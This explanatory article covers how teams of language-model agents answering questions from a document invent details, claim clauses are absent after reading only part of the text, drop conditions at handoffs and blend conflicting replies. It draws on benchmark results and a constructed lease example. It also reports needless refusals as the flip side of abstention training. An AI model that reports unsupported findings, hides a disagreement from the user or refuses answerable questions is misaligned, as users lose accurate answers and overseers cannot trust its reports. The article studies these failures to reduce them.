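# How teams of language-model agents invent details and contradict each other when answering questions about a document

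## What does it mean for a team of agents to answer from a document?

Document question answering means answering a question from a particular text, such as a contract or a novel, rather than from general knowledge. A single language model (a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it) can do this alone when given the document and the question. Many systems split the job among several models. Some read the document, one writes the answer, and they pass notes to each other in between. Much of the trouble with such teams starts in the notes, because the model that writes the answer has often never received the document itself.

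An *agent* is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a search function. Its output goes to other agents or to a person. The *lead*, or orchestrator, is the agent that hands out questions, collects the replies and writes the final answer. A *worker* reads some or all of the document and reports to the lead. The stretch of text a worker receives is its *part*, which technical papers call a chunk. A *handoff* is when one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

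The *context* is the text a model can read as it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a developer documentation page from the company that makes the Claude models, compares it to working memory and distinguishes it from the text used to train the model. An agent cannot consult anything outside its context unless it has a tool for doing so, in which case the tool's result is added to the context. So a worker that received only pages 1 to 20 of a document, and has no tool for fetching more, cannot read page 21, and its context may not show that page 21 exists.

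### Why divide the reading at all

Researchers first split documents among agents because the texts were too long for one model to take in at once. Models count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at one time. The model used in *LongAgent* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2024), an early team for reading long texts, could take in about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. Splitting the text made it possible to ask the team questions about inputs of 128,000 tokens.

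That reason mostly no longer applies to a single document. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, count about 753,000 tokens in *War and Peace*, and several current models accept a million or more. Collections of documents can still exceed a model's limit. The 1,479 news articles that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) used as test material in *VeriTrail* total 1.19 million tokens.

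But a model may still read a text poorly when it fits in the window. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. How far they fall depends on the kind of question. In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 tokens and up. The leading commercial models were close to perfect at finding a stated fact even in 512,000 tokens. They did much worse when they had to follow a long series of changes without writing code, such as tracking the number of coins in each pile as coins move between piles. On three tasks of this sort, they often did no better than naive baselines. Finding a fee that a lease states once is the easy kind of task, while working out the fee after three amendments is closer to the hard kind. In *ATLAS* (2026), which covers 26 models, most scores fell by about the same amount with each doubling of length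 up to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, some models' scores dropped sharply, while others lost only another 5 to 15 points by a million tokens.

Long contexts are also slow and expensive. Belcak and colleagues measured three openly available models and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Workers that each read a short part of the document avoid some of this delay and expense, and they can read at the same time. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that starts three to five workers at once, each running several searches in parallel, and reports that this cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. This saves time but not computation, since the same post reports that multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

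### Three arrangements, and what each agent can see

In *LongAgent*, a leader directs workers that each hold a different part of the document. The leader breaks the user's question into simpler ones and puts each of them to all the workers, which answer only from their own parts. After each round, the leader asks something new, declares that the replies conflict, or answers the user's question. The leader receives the question and the replies but not the document. Workers see each other's parts only if the leader finds a conflict and makes the two workers who disagree share theirs.

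Later systems add layers. In *HMARS* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), each bottom-level agent is assigned a stretch of pages, which a small model summarizes. Middle-level agents work from those summaries, not the pages, and send down hints about what to look for. The bottom level then picks out relevant pages, and the model that writes the answer receives them in their original wording. Unlike the leader in *LongAgent*, this model reads the document's actual text, but only the text that a weaker model chose.

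An agent can also be responsible for a text without having read all of it. *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) assigns one agent to each document in a collection and lets it search only that document. The agent may run at most five searches, each returning five passages of up to 1,000 tokens. Its *coverage*, meaning how much it has read of what the question asks about, is limited to those passages. Its report still goes to the next stage as the findings for that document.

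**A chain.** Here the agents stand in a line, and each knows the earlier stages only through the message from the agent before it. In the barest version that message is all an agent gets. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Agents*, give each worker a fresh part of the text as well. If pᵢ is the i-th part, q the question and mᵢ the message that worker i writes, then

mᵢ = model(instructions, mᵢ₋₁, pᵢ, q)

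and the lead, which they call the manager, works from the last message and the question only. The attraction is that a later worker can build on an earlier one. If an early part of a lease defines "the Deposit" and a later part sets out when the tenant forfeits it, the later worker can join the two, which workers reading in isolation cannot do. The price is that anything from the opening pages has to survive every rewriting after it. On questions about whole books and film scripts, the chain averaged about twelve workers. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the manager all the messages instead of the last one. Results got worse, which they put down to confusion from messages that conflicted.

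Model Council, a mode of the Researcher tool that Microsoft sells with its office software, sends one question to research agents built on GPT and on Claude. It keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree and differ. Those agents answer the same question but don't necessarily work from a fixed text. The team in *CEPO* (2026), a framework for improving the prompts of multi-agent systems, is closer to the case of a single document. One agent inspects the text that software has extracted from a page, another inspects the image of the page, and a final agent writes the answer from the record of their discussion. The image agent may catch a figure that the extraction garbled, but the final agent cannot check the page itself. The prompts therefore tell the agents to mention when they could see only some of the pages, and to flag a conflict instead of merging rival answers.

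### Faithful and true

An answer is *faithful* if the source document supports it, whether or not it is true. Metropolitansky and Larson require strong implication, meaning that a careful reader would infer the whole claim from the source without assumptions or outside knowledge. A claim fails if the source contradicts it or doesn't address it.

One of their test claims was that Nvidia collaborates with other technology giants. The articles used as evidence described dealings with Alphabet and Oracle but neither called them giants nor implied it. Hardly anyone would dispute the claim, but the articles don't fully support it, because the description of the companies as giants has to come from elsewhere. An answer can also be faithful to its document and still be wrong. If a lease sets a fee that local law forbids, an answer that gives the fee is faithful to the lease, but a tenant who relies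 on it may pay money she does not owe.

Content that fails this test is called closed-domain hallucination or, more plainly, invented detail. It is presented as coming from the document, but the document does not support it. Open-domain hallucination, where a model answers from its training without a source text, is a different problem with different remedies.

### One generating step or several

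A search tool that returns passages word for word can return the wrong ones, but it cannot alter them. A step in which a model writes, which Metropolitansky and Larson call a generative step, can change the text or add to it. A system that retrieves passages and has one model answer from them has one generative step. *LongAgent* and *Chain of Agents* have several, because what one model writes becomes the material for the next.

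A team that works in several steps can read all of a long document without truncating it, so less is lost at the start. But each added step can also introduce an error, which later steps can repeat. Suppose each rewriting keeps a given fact intact 98% of the time and errors are independent. After twelve rewritings, the fact survives with probability 0.98¹², or about 78%. Real errors are not independent, and a later agent with access to the right page might correct one, so this calculation only roughly illustrates how small error rates accumulate.

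Metropolitansky and Larson studied summaries of 22 books that models had produced in stages, first summarising short stretches and then merging the summaries until one remained. Their method for tracing unsupported claims to their likely origin attributed 20% to the first summaries, 47% to the intermediate merging and 32% to the final merge. Each book had dozens of first-stage summaries but, on average, fewer than four merging steps. A merging step therefore looks far more likely to introduce errors than a first-stage summary, although many early errors may have dropped out before the end. The figures are rough, since each version of the method correctly caught and traced only about 24 claims, and they come from summaries written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are now old.

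### A constructed example: section 7 of a lease

In a made-up example, a tenant asks a team of agents whether section 7 of her lease lets her end it early. Clause 7.3 lets her leave after the first year if she gives sixty days' written notice and pays two months' rent. The system has split the lease into pieces by length, and one split falls in the middle of section 7.

| Agent | Context | Output |
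| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker A | The question, and the lease up to the end of clause 7.3 | Section 7 lets the tenant leave early for a fee of two months' rent. |
| Worker B | The question, and the lease from clause 7.4 onwards | Section 7 has no term about ending the lease early. |
| Lead | The question and the two replies | Section 7 gives no right to end the lease early, but the landlord may agree to it for a fee of two months' rent. |

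The final answer reads smoothly, and it takes away a right that the tenant has. Several things went wrong on the way to it.

The landlord's agreement is an *invented detail*. Nothing in the lease makes the right depend on it, and neither worker mentioned it. The lead introduced it when writing a sentence in which both replies could be true.

Worker B made a *false absence claim*, a statement that the document or a section lacks something it contains. B could justifiably have said that the lease has no such term from clause 7.4 onwards, but it made the claim about all of section 7 after reading only half of it.

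Worker A's reply is accurate, but it leaves out the notice period and the one-year condition, both of which A had read. This is *omission at a handoff*, and the lead cannot see it because a reply missing two conditions still looks complete. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026), a study of how agents detect conflicting facts when reviewing documents, gives a similar example with two revenue figures for one company. A worker reads the second figure but leaves it out of its summary, so the lead, which has only the first, does not detect the conflict.

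In the lease case, the lead did receive conflicting replies. They cannot both be right about section 7, but the lead neither sent a worker back to the text nor told the tenant that the workers disagreed. This is an *unresolved contradiction*. Blending the replies hides the contradiction better than picking the wrong side would have, because the tenant gets no hint that any worker reported a plain right to leave.

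Agents can also disagree when neither has made a mistake. Suppose a schedule at the back of the lease puts the fee at three months' rent. A worker with clause 7.3 and a worker with the schedule will then report different fees. Both reports will be accurate, so rereading will not resolve the disagreement. Metropolitansky and Larson use a separate verdict, "inconclusive", for claims on which the source is ambiguous or contradicts itself. A useful answer gives both figures and says where each appears in the lease. A lead that has only the replies cannot tell this situation from the one with workers A and B, because in both cases the replies conflict and the lead has not read the pages that would show why.

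## Why does an agent invent an answer that its part of the document does not contain?

In the lease example, the lead invented details when it combined two conflicting replies into one sentence. Workers also invent details, typically when the lead asks for something that their part doesn't contain, which is normal when a document is divided.

Suppose a tenant asks what fee she must pay to leave her lease early. A single model given the whole lease has the answer in its text. A team splits the lease into 43 parts and gives each part to a different worker, along with the same question. If the fee appears only in clause 7.3, 42 workers get a question that their text can't answer. The question also implies that there is a fee to find. The worker with the parking rules sees the same wording as the worker with clause 7.3, and its context may not show that other workers exist.

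Instructions can make this worse. In one run from Zhao and colleagues' *LongAgent*, the lead's instructions say that the workers' documents "may contain answers", which implies that some may not. The workers' instructions omit this and say that the answer "must be extracted from the given passages". Taken literally, that rules out replying that the passages contain no answer.

A worker in this position can still give a plausible answer. If many leases in its training data charge two months' rent for leaving early, "two months' rent" is a likely continuation whether or not the worker has read clause 7.3. Zhao and colleagues trace most of their agent team's errors to workers in this position, who answered from memory or made something up. An answer from memory is an invented detail even if it happens to be correct.

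### The incentive to guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-part explanation of why a model would answer instead of replying that it found nothing.

One explanation concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting, the share of such facts that a model gets wrong just after pretraining is at least roughly the share that appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

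The second half explains why later training doesn't remove the habit. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns zero. Of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine used grading of this kind. Developers select and tune models partly by these scores, so they end up favouring models that guess. The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess earns on average

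p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and guessing pays only for a model that is more than 90% likely to be right.

The first half of this argument is about facts that a model has to remember, so it mostly doesn't apply to a worker, which can read its part to check whether a fee is mentioned. The second half does apply, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds no confident answer, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

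Guessing does, if anything, more harm in a team than in an exam. A student who leaves a question blank gets no marks for it, but a worker can report nothing without hurting the team's answer, provided another worker has the clause. A correct guess then only repeats what the other worker will report, and a wrong one gives the lead a conflict to resolve.

A line in the worker's instructions about the penalty for a false reply is probably worth having, but it wouldn't be enough by itself. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 factual questions, without any source document, to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often when the prompt offered more credit for abstaining, but they still guessed too much. At the settings equivalent to losing three or nine points for an error,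 all four scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

Incentives are probably not the only cause, and part of the process can be seen inside the models. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model wrote its first word, they compared its score for the likeliest opening of an answer with its score for the likeliest opening of a refusal. In 97.6% of cases, the model went on to do whichever had the higher score. The balance usually shifted towards refusal when a question had no answer, so the models did have information that the answer was missing. Even so, the answer score was higher for an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

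According to Nguyen and colleagues, the components that promote answering act mostly in earlier layers of the network, while those that promote refusal act later and are often too weak to reverse the result. Moderately strengthening the refusal components cut unsupported answers from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 32.0% to 41.5%. These results fit the idea that training has made models more inclined to answer, though they don't establish that test scores caused this inclination.

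### What *LongAgent* found

Zhao and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024 with a team built on LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from Meta. They trained the lead agent on 1,000 sample runs per task, which GPT-4 generated and people checked. They trained the question-answering workers on 25,000 examples, including 15,000 in which the text did not answer the question and the correct response was to decline. All the workers were copies of one trained model, however many a document needed.

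In the main test, Zhao and colleagues hid a passage with the answer among as many as 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, and replaced key names in the passage so that models couldn't rely on memory. The team of agents averaged 81.53% correct, against 62.00% for GPT-4 Turbo reading the whole text. When a question needed two passages, the scores were closer, at 55.33% and 50.37%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller lead mainly to the small model's difficulty in breaking complex questions into steps.

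Those comparisons are out of date, since current models find single facts in much longer texts, but the observation about workers is still useful. Workers were usually right when their part contained the answer, but they often made one up when it didn't, even after training on thousands of examples of declining to answer.

When Zhao and colleagues increased the share of unanswerable examples, correct refusals rose from 51.0% to 78.6%. But accuracy on answerable questions fell from 83.3% to 78.3% as the ratio of unanswerable to answerable examples rose from 1:2 to 3:2, and some workers now declined to answer even when the answer was in their part.

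Part size also affected fabrication, which became less common as parts grew from 500 to 2,000 tokens, then considerably more common beyond that. Zhao and colleagues suggest that fabrication fell at first because the parts were getting closer in length to the training texts, which ran to about 3,000 tokens, and then rose because the model struggled with longer parts. If they are right about the rise, some fabrication happens because the worker can't tell that the answer is absent, not because it tends to guess. Larger parts also require fewer workers. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 256 workers at 500 tokens each, but only 64 at 2,000.

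A refusal rate of 78.6% may sound tolerable for one worker. In a team of 43 where one worker has the answer, the other 42 would produce

42 × 0.214 ≈ 9

false replies on average, against one true reply at best. If the workers erred independently, all 42 would decline correctly about once in 25,000 questions. To bring the average below one false reply, each worker would have to decline correctly more than 97.6% of the time.

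### Twenty-two workers against one

In one published run, workers were asked where someone called Sander had published an article questioning racial preferences in law schools. Twenty-two answered the Wall Street Journal. One, worker 5, gave the answer in the document, the Yale Law Journal. The workers are numbered up to 43, and if that was the whole team, 22 of the 42 workers without the passage fabricated an answer, more than twice the average rate.

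A majority vote would have chosen the wrong newspaper by a wide margin. Voting works when voters are more likely to be right than wrong and make their mistakes independently, so that the wrong votes are spread over many answers and the right answer gets the most. Here almost none of the agents had read the relevant passage, and their mistakes were not independent because they were copies of one model answering the same question, with only the irrelevant text differing between them. Without evidence, each copy guesses from the same learned associations about where such an article might appear.

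The chance that two false replies match depends on how concentrated the model's guesses are. If a fabricating worker gives reply j with probability qⱼ, and workers draw their guesses independently from this distribution, two of them match with probability Σqⱼ². With ten equally likely guesses, that is 10%. If one guess has a 90% probability, it is at least 81%. Voting can also fail when the guesses are scattered, because nine different false replies and one true one would give the lead ten answers with one vote each.

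The other published runs were less lopsided. When the lead asked for the population of Quanzhou in 2002, one worker invented a figure of 1.5 million; the correct figure was 658,798. In a search for a long random code, two workers invented different strings of mostly nines. Three illustrative runs are too few to estimate how often false replies agree, but they show that the cases behind an average of nine can be very different.

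In the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 answered each question twice and kept its first answer only if it judged the two consistent. Going by the published scores, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and correct answers from 49% to 42%. The check therefore removed most of the errors, but about a quarter of the answers it kept were wrong, which is a good reason not to treat agreement between copies as independent confirmation.

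### Joining two parts and asking again

Zhao and colleagues resolve conflicts by rereading instead of voting. In the Sander run, the procedure went as follows:

1. The lead set aside the workers that had declined to answer.
2. It grouped identical replies. The grouping was literal, so 21 workers that wrote "the Wall Street Journal" formed one group and worker 20, which wrote "The" with a capital, formed another. Worker 5 was alone in a third.
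3. It picked worker 43 from the first group and worker 5 from the group with the Yale answer, joined their parts, and had the question asked again over the joined text. The new reply was the Yale Law Journal.
4. It dropped the group whose original reply differed from the new one, which removed 21 workers at once.
5. It repeated the comparison with workers 5 and 20. The reply was again the Yale Law Journal, which left one group and one answer.

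Two rereadings overturned 22 false replies, regardless of the size of each group. The method works because a model that guesses without the passage usually answers correctly once given it. Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 18.9% across lengths from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, with larger gains on longer texts, where more workers invent answers. The average gain is about as large as the agent team's advantage over GPT-4 Turbo on single-passage questions.

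However, the repair begins only when replies conflict. Suppose worker 5's part had been missing from the document. The other 22 workers' replies would have stayed the same, and the lead would have received what looked like overwhelming agreement. The stray capital letter might have triggered a rereading, but joining two parts that both lack the passage only gives the model another chance to guess. So the repair offers the least protection when the document contains no answer, as when a tenant asks about a fee that the lease doesn't set.

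It also fails if the one worker with the passage wrongly says that its part doesn't contain the answer. The lead sets that worker aside in the first step and then has only false replies to compare. Training workers to refuse more often makes this more likely.

When the lease gives two different fees, the procedure still eliminates groups until one remains, so the tenant would probably hear about only one fee. The repair also joins parts only when their replies differ, without checking whether the parts complete each other. A joined text is up to twice as long as either part, which may push a small model into the range of lengths where Zhao and colleagues saw more fabrication.

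### How well do newer models decline?

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested more than 30 models on questions with deliberately damaged evidence. They started with 100 answerable questions for each of two tests and altered the question or the text, for example by removing a chief executive's name or adding a second, conflicting revenue figure. This produced 1,600 cases with a short context from one document and 1,506 with several documents. Mild alterations left the question answerable, so a model couldn't score well by always refusing.

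Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy on single documents, at 73.0%. Its accuracy fell to 36.1% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%.

These numbers probably understate how well a worker does when its part lacks the answer. A refusal counted only if the model also chose the right reason from six categories, but a lead can use "I can't answer from this text" even when the stated reason is wrong. Missing information was also one of the easiest categories, and models often chose it when the real problem was something else.

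The trade-off between guessing and over-caution is harder to dismiss. GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases that called for it, but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Across models on the single-document test, those that missed fewer refusals tended to make more needless ones (a correlation of −0.78). Giving Claude Sonnet 4 up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. Training had more effect in the OLMo 2 family of open models, where training on preferences between pairs of responses beat ordinary training on example responses at every size and multiplied refusal accuracy by 3.4 at 7 billion parameters.

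In September 2026, Franzone, Noël and colleagues tested models in a position closer to a worker's in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*. They used 100 expert questions about a handbook of criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they removed the passage that answered it, along with the rest of its topic, and gave four open models (GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B and Ministral 3 14B) ten other passages from the handbook.

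The models correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time when given randomly chosen passages. When a search picked passages for their similarity to the question, the rate fell to between 73.8% and 76.8% for three of the four search methods. It was 90.0% for the fourth, an older method that mostly returned unrelated passages.

A worker's part probably falls between these conditions. All the parts of a lease share the same parties and vocabulary, but most won't resemble the question as closely as passages picked by a search. The table applies the measured rates to 42 workers whose parts don't contain the answer. The tests differ, so the table indicates only rough scale and doesn't rank the systems.

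| Test condition | Correct refusals | Expected false replies from 42 workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues, lowest reported rate | 51.0% | 20.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues, more unanswerable training examples | 78.6% | 9.0 |
| Franzone and colleagues, most confusing passages | 73.8% | 11.0 |
| Franzone and colleagues, random passages | 95.0% | 2.1 |

Even in the most favourable row, the lead gets about two false replies per question. These tests don't include the newest commercial models, which may well do better, but those models would need a refusal rate near 98% before a team of this size usually had fewer false replies than true ones.

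The models in the legal test also left some questions unanswered when they had the passage that contained the answer. They attempted an answer 81.2% of the time when Franzone and colleagues supplied that passage alone, but only 70% to 75% of the time when nine similar passages surrounded it.

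## Why does one agent say something is missing when another agent has read it?

A worker without the relevant passage should decline to answer, but its wording can mislead the lead agent. For example, a tenant might ask about an early-termination fee set in clause 7.3, which only another worker has read. The first worker can accurately report, "I found no early-termination fee in the clauses I have." If it instead reports, "The lease sets no early-termination fee," it still gives no figure, but it has answered the tenant's question incorrectly.

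Several faults produce replies of the second kind. In the lease example, worker B never received the clause, because the system had split section 7 in two. A worker responsible for the whole section can also miss a clause if its tool returns only part of the text. Some file readers return only the beginning of a long file, and search tools, like the one in *SPD-RAG*, return only their best matches.

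A worker may also overlook a clause that is in its context. Models in Franzone and colleagues' legal test sometimes seem to have done this when similar passages surrounded the right one. Unfamiliar wording makes this more likely. If the tenant asks about a cancellation fee and it appears in clause 7.3 as "a sum payable on surrender of the term", a keyword search for "cancellation" will find nothing, and even a worker that reads the clause may not recognize the sum as a cancellation fee.

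The fault can also lie in the handoff. Worker B could accurately report that the lease has no such term from clause 7.4 onwards, and the lead could shorten this to "section 7 has no such term". Neither agent has misread anything, but the lead's version also covers the clauses before 7.4, which were not in Worker B's part.

These faults need different repairs. A second reading of the same text may catch a clause that the worker overlooked. It can't help worker B, whose text doesn't contain the clause, and it is pointless if the lead dropped a qualifier. The lead can't tell which of these happened if all it has is "no such term".

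### When absence supports a "no"

Showing that a document contains something takes much less evidence than showing that it doesn't. A worker can prove that clause 7.3 is in the lease by quoting it, even if the worker has read nothing else. To show that the lease has no such clause, the team has to read every place where the clause could be.

The lease contains a detail if any part of it does, so a single worker's "yes" is enough. The lease lacks the detail only if every part lacks it, and one worker's "no" establishes that for only one part.

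Even if every worker reports that its part doesn't contain the answer, the document still might, because the relevant clause can be split between two parts. One part might end with "the tenant may end this lease after the first year" and the next begin with "on payment of two months' rent". If the lead asks what it costs to leave early, both workers may honestly reply that their part doesn't answer the question, since the first sees no fee and the second can't tell what the payment is for.

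Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, give the condition a formal statement. Let S(q) be the scope of the question and S(E) the scope of the evidence. If the evidence contains no sign of the thing in question, it justifies a "no" only when

the evidence is complete for S(E), and S(q) ⊆ S(E)

where ⊆ means "lies wholly within". Worker B's evidence is complete for clause 7.4 onwards, so it passes the first test. It fails the second, because section 7 doesn't lie wholly within that stretch. An agent that searches the whole lease and reads the top 25 passages has the opposite problem. Its passages come from the right document but don't cover all of it. Both agents should answer "unknown".

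### How well do models judge coverage?

Min and colleagues built a test called CROWN-QA around this condition. Its main part is 2,500 pairs of synthetic examples, and both examples in a pair have the same question and facts. In one pair, the question is whether a fictional conference published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Both versions list the same three titles, none of which matches. In one version the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings, so the right answer is no. In the other they come from a "highlights digest", so the right answer is unknown.

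In half of the pairs, the weaker version is incomplete in this way. In the other half, it is complete but too narrow, such as an index of only the conference's main track when the question is about all tracks.

*Over-closure* is answering "no" when the evidence doesn't cover the question, and *under-closure* is answering "unknown" when it does. The pairs help detect a model that favors one answer, because a model that always answered "no" or always answered "unknown" would get half the examples right but no complete pair.

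Min and colleagues tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. With a plain prompt, Haiku wrongly answered "no" in 40.8% of cases where the evidence didn't cover the question, and needlessly answered "unknown" in 11.8% of cases where it did. Qwen's rates were 37.2% and 21.6%. Gemma's were 76.0% and 0.9%, because it answered "no" to most examples of both kinds.

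The hardest examples required a model to infer from a word like "digest" or "bulletin" that a list was partial. Haiku answered 13.1% of these correctly. It answered no to nearly everything in the group, so its 96.2% accuracy on the matching complete lists shows little skill.

The table gives Haiku's results with different prompts. "The rule" is an instruction to answer "no" only when the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question.

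| Prompt | Wrong "no" | Needless "unknown" | Correct on implicitly partial lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 40.8% | 11.8% | 13.1% |
| The rule | 13.3% | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| The rule, plus "unknown" when in doubt | 12.1% | 21.7% | 39.7% |
| The rule, plus a second look at the answer | 16.6% | 13.1% | 22.4% |
| The rule, plus step-by-step reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 22.1% |

Much of this is a trade of wrong "no" answers for needless "unknown" ones. Adding the rule cut Haiku's wrong "no" answers by two thirds but raised its needless "unknown" answers by nearly two thirds. The trade was starker for Qwen, where adding a second look to the rule cut wrong "no" answers from 26.9% to 8.8% but raised needless "unknown" answers from 13.2% to 42.3%.

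This is probably because an instruction can make a model more willing to answer "unknown" without making it better at recognising a partial list. A model that mistakes a digest of highlights for a full list can follow the instruction exactly and still answer "no". Min and colleagues found some evidence for this with another prompt, which asked the models to describe the scope of the question and the coverage of the evidence along with their verdict. When the result was wrong, the first mistake was most often in the description of coverage, as it was in 45% of Haiku's errors, 50% of Qwen's and 72% of Gemma's.

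Step-by-step reasoning lowered both of Haiku's error rates relative to the plain prompt, instead of lowering one and raising the other. It helped far more when the text stated its coverage outright. On such pairs where one version was partial, Haiku's accuracy rose from 38.0% with the plain prompt to 100% with the rule and reasoning. When the text only implied its coverage, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.1%. Builders of agent teams can make use of this, because the system that splits a document has a record of which pages it sent to each worker and can list them at the top of each part.

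Min and colleagues also used real documents, and one of these tests closely resembles worker B's situation. The model must say whether section 5 of a drug label, "Warnings and Precautions", contains a certain phrase, and it gets either the whole section or a single numbered subsection. With the plain prompt, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 41.2% of the lone subsections, so it made worker B's mistake on most of them. Adding the rule alone lowered this to 24.3%. With both the rule and reasoning, Haiku was right about every subsection and every full section. With that same prompt, the two open models also got every subsection right and at least 94% of the full sections.

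So worker B's mistake looks avoidable, at least when the headings and numbering in the text show where it starts and stops. A lease divided by a splitter may lack these cues, since a part can begin mid-sentence with its heading in another worker's part. The same prompt also helped much less with incomplete lists of titles from real conference proceedings, where Haiku was right 27.8% of the time, Gemma 3.4% and Qwen 66.5%.

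These tests measure whether a "no" is justified, not whether it is true. In the drug-label test, the phrase was also missing from the full section, so a model that answered no after reading one subsection was correct by luck. Grading only the answer would have given it full credit. In a team, a worker that answers no after reading only its own part could be wrong, because the passage may well be in another worker's part.

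### Gaps that leave no trace

If a tool drops three pages from the middle of a lease, the text before and after the gap is usually joined with nothing to mark the omission. A worker trying to report accurately how much of the lease it read can then still get it wrong.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested how well models notice missing text. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. They then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked them to list the missing lines, which a simple program can do perfectly.

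The scores combine the share of missing lines that a model listed with the share of its listed lines that were really missing, and a perfect score is 100. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. Extra text was much easier to spot. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into the poems instead of removing lines, the three models they tried scored close to 99.5.

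Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are of historical interest, but a follow-up experiment is more useful in practice. When Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had removed a line, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of underscores also helped, but less.

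Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on different parts of its context as it writes, because a deletion leaves no text for attention to pick out. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows where each missing line was. Either way, a tool that leaves out pages should put a note where they would have been. The note matters more for a worker than it did for the models in this test, because the worker has no original to compare its text with.

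### One report against nine

Suppose a lead agent gives each of ten workers a different tenth of the lease. One worker reports a clause that lets the tenant leave early, and the other nine report finding none. A majority vote would reject the clause, but ten accurate workers would give these same reports if the clause appeared in only one part.

How much the lead should believe the lone report depends on four quantities:

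- p, the probability that the clause exists, as judged before any replies come in
- m, the miss rate, or the chance that the worker with the clause fails to report it
- f, the fabrication rate, or the chance that a worker without the clause reports one anyway
- n, the number of workers

Assume that the workers err independently and that the clause, if it exists, is in one part only. If the clause exists, there are two ways to get exactly one report. The worker with the clause reports it and the others invent nothing, which has probability (1−m)(1−f)ⁿ⁻¹. Or that worker misses it and exactly one of the others invents one, which has probability m(n−1)f(1−f)ⁿ⁻². If the clause doesn't exist, one of the n workers must have invented it while the rest did not, which has probability nf(1−f)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the first two, added together, by the third gives the odds that the clause exists:

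p/(1−p) × [(1−m)/(nf) + (n−1)m/(n(1−f))]

With p = 0.5, m = 0.1 and ten workers, the result depends heavily on the fabrication rate.

| Fabrication rate f | Probability that the clause exists |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 82% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 36% |

At a fabrication rate of 10%, the lone report doesn't change the lead's estimate of the probability that the clause exists. The bracket equals 1 whenever f = 1/n, whatever the miss rate, so workers in a bigger team must fabricate less often for a single report to count in favour of the clause. With 43 workers, the threshold is about 2.3%, and a fabrication rate of 5%, which matches the best refusal rate in Franzone and colleagues' test, would lower the probability to about 34%.

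The nine negative replies have little effect on this calculation, because those nine workers weren't given the clause and should find nothing. If all ten had read the whole lease, nine readers who each catch a real clause 90% of the time would all have had to miss it, so the lone report would almost certainly be an invention. If the workers don't say how much of the lease they read, the lead can't tell which case applies.

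All of this applies when the worker reports a clause without quoting it. If the worker quotes the clause and a program finds the quotation in the lease, the fabrication rate hardly matters, but the lead still has to decide whether the clause means what the worker thinks it means.

Real workers don't err independently, especially if they are copies of one model. Shared errors can make a report more or less trustworthy. Suppose each worker has a 38% chance of inventing an answer on half of all questions and a 2% chance on the other half. The average is 20%, as in the last row of the table. But questions of the first kind tend to produce several false reports at once, so a lone report probably comes from a question of the second kind, and the probability that the clause exists is about 78% instead of 36%. Several agreeing reports, however, deserve less trust than they would if workers erred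 independently, as the 22 workers who named the wrong newspaper in *LongAgent* showed.

Having a second worker reread part of the document helps the lead less when both workers tend to miss the same things. If each worker has a 10% chance of overlooking a clause and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both overlook it is 1%. But if they are copies of the same model and the clause's odd wording causes them to make the same mistake, the chance stays near 10%.

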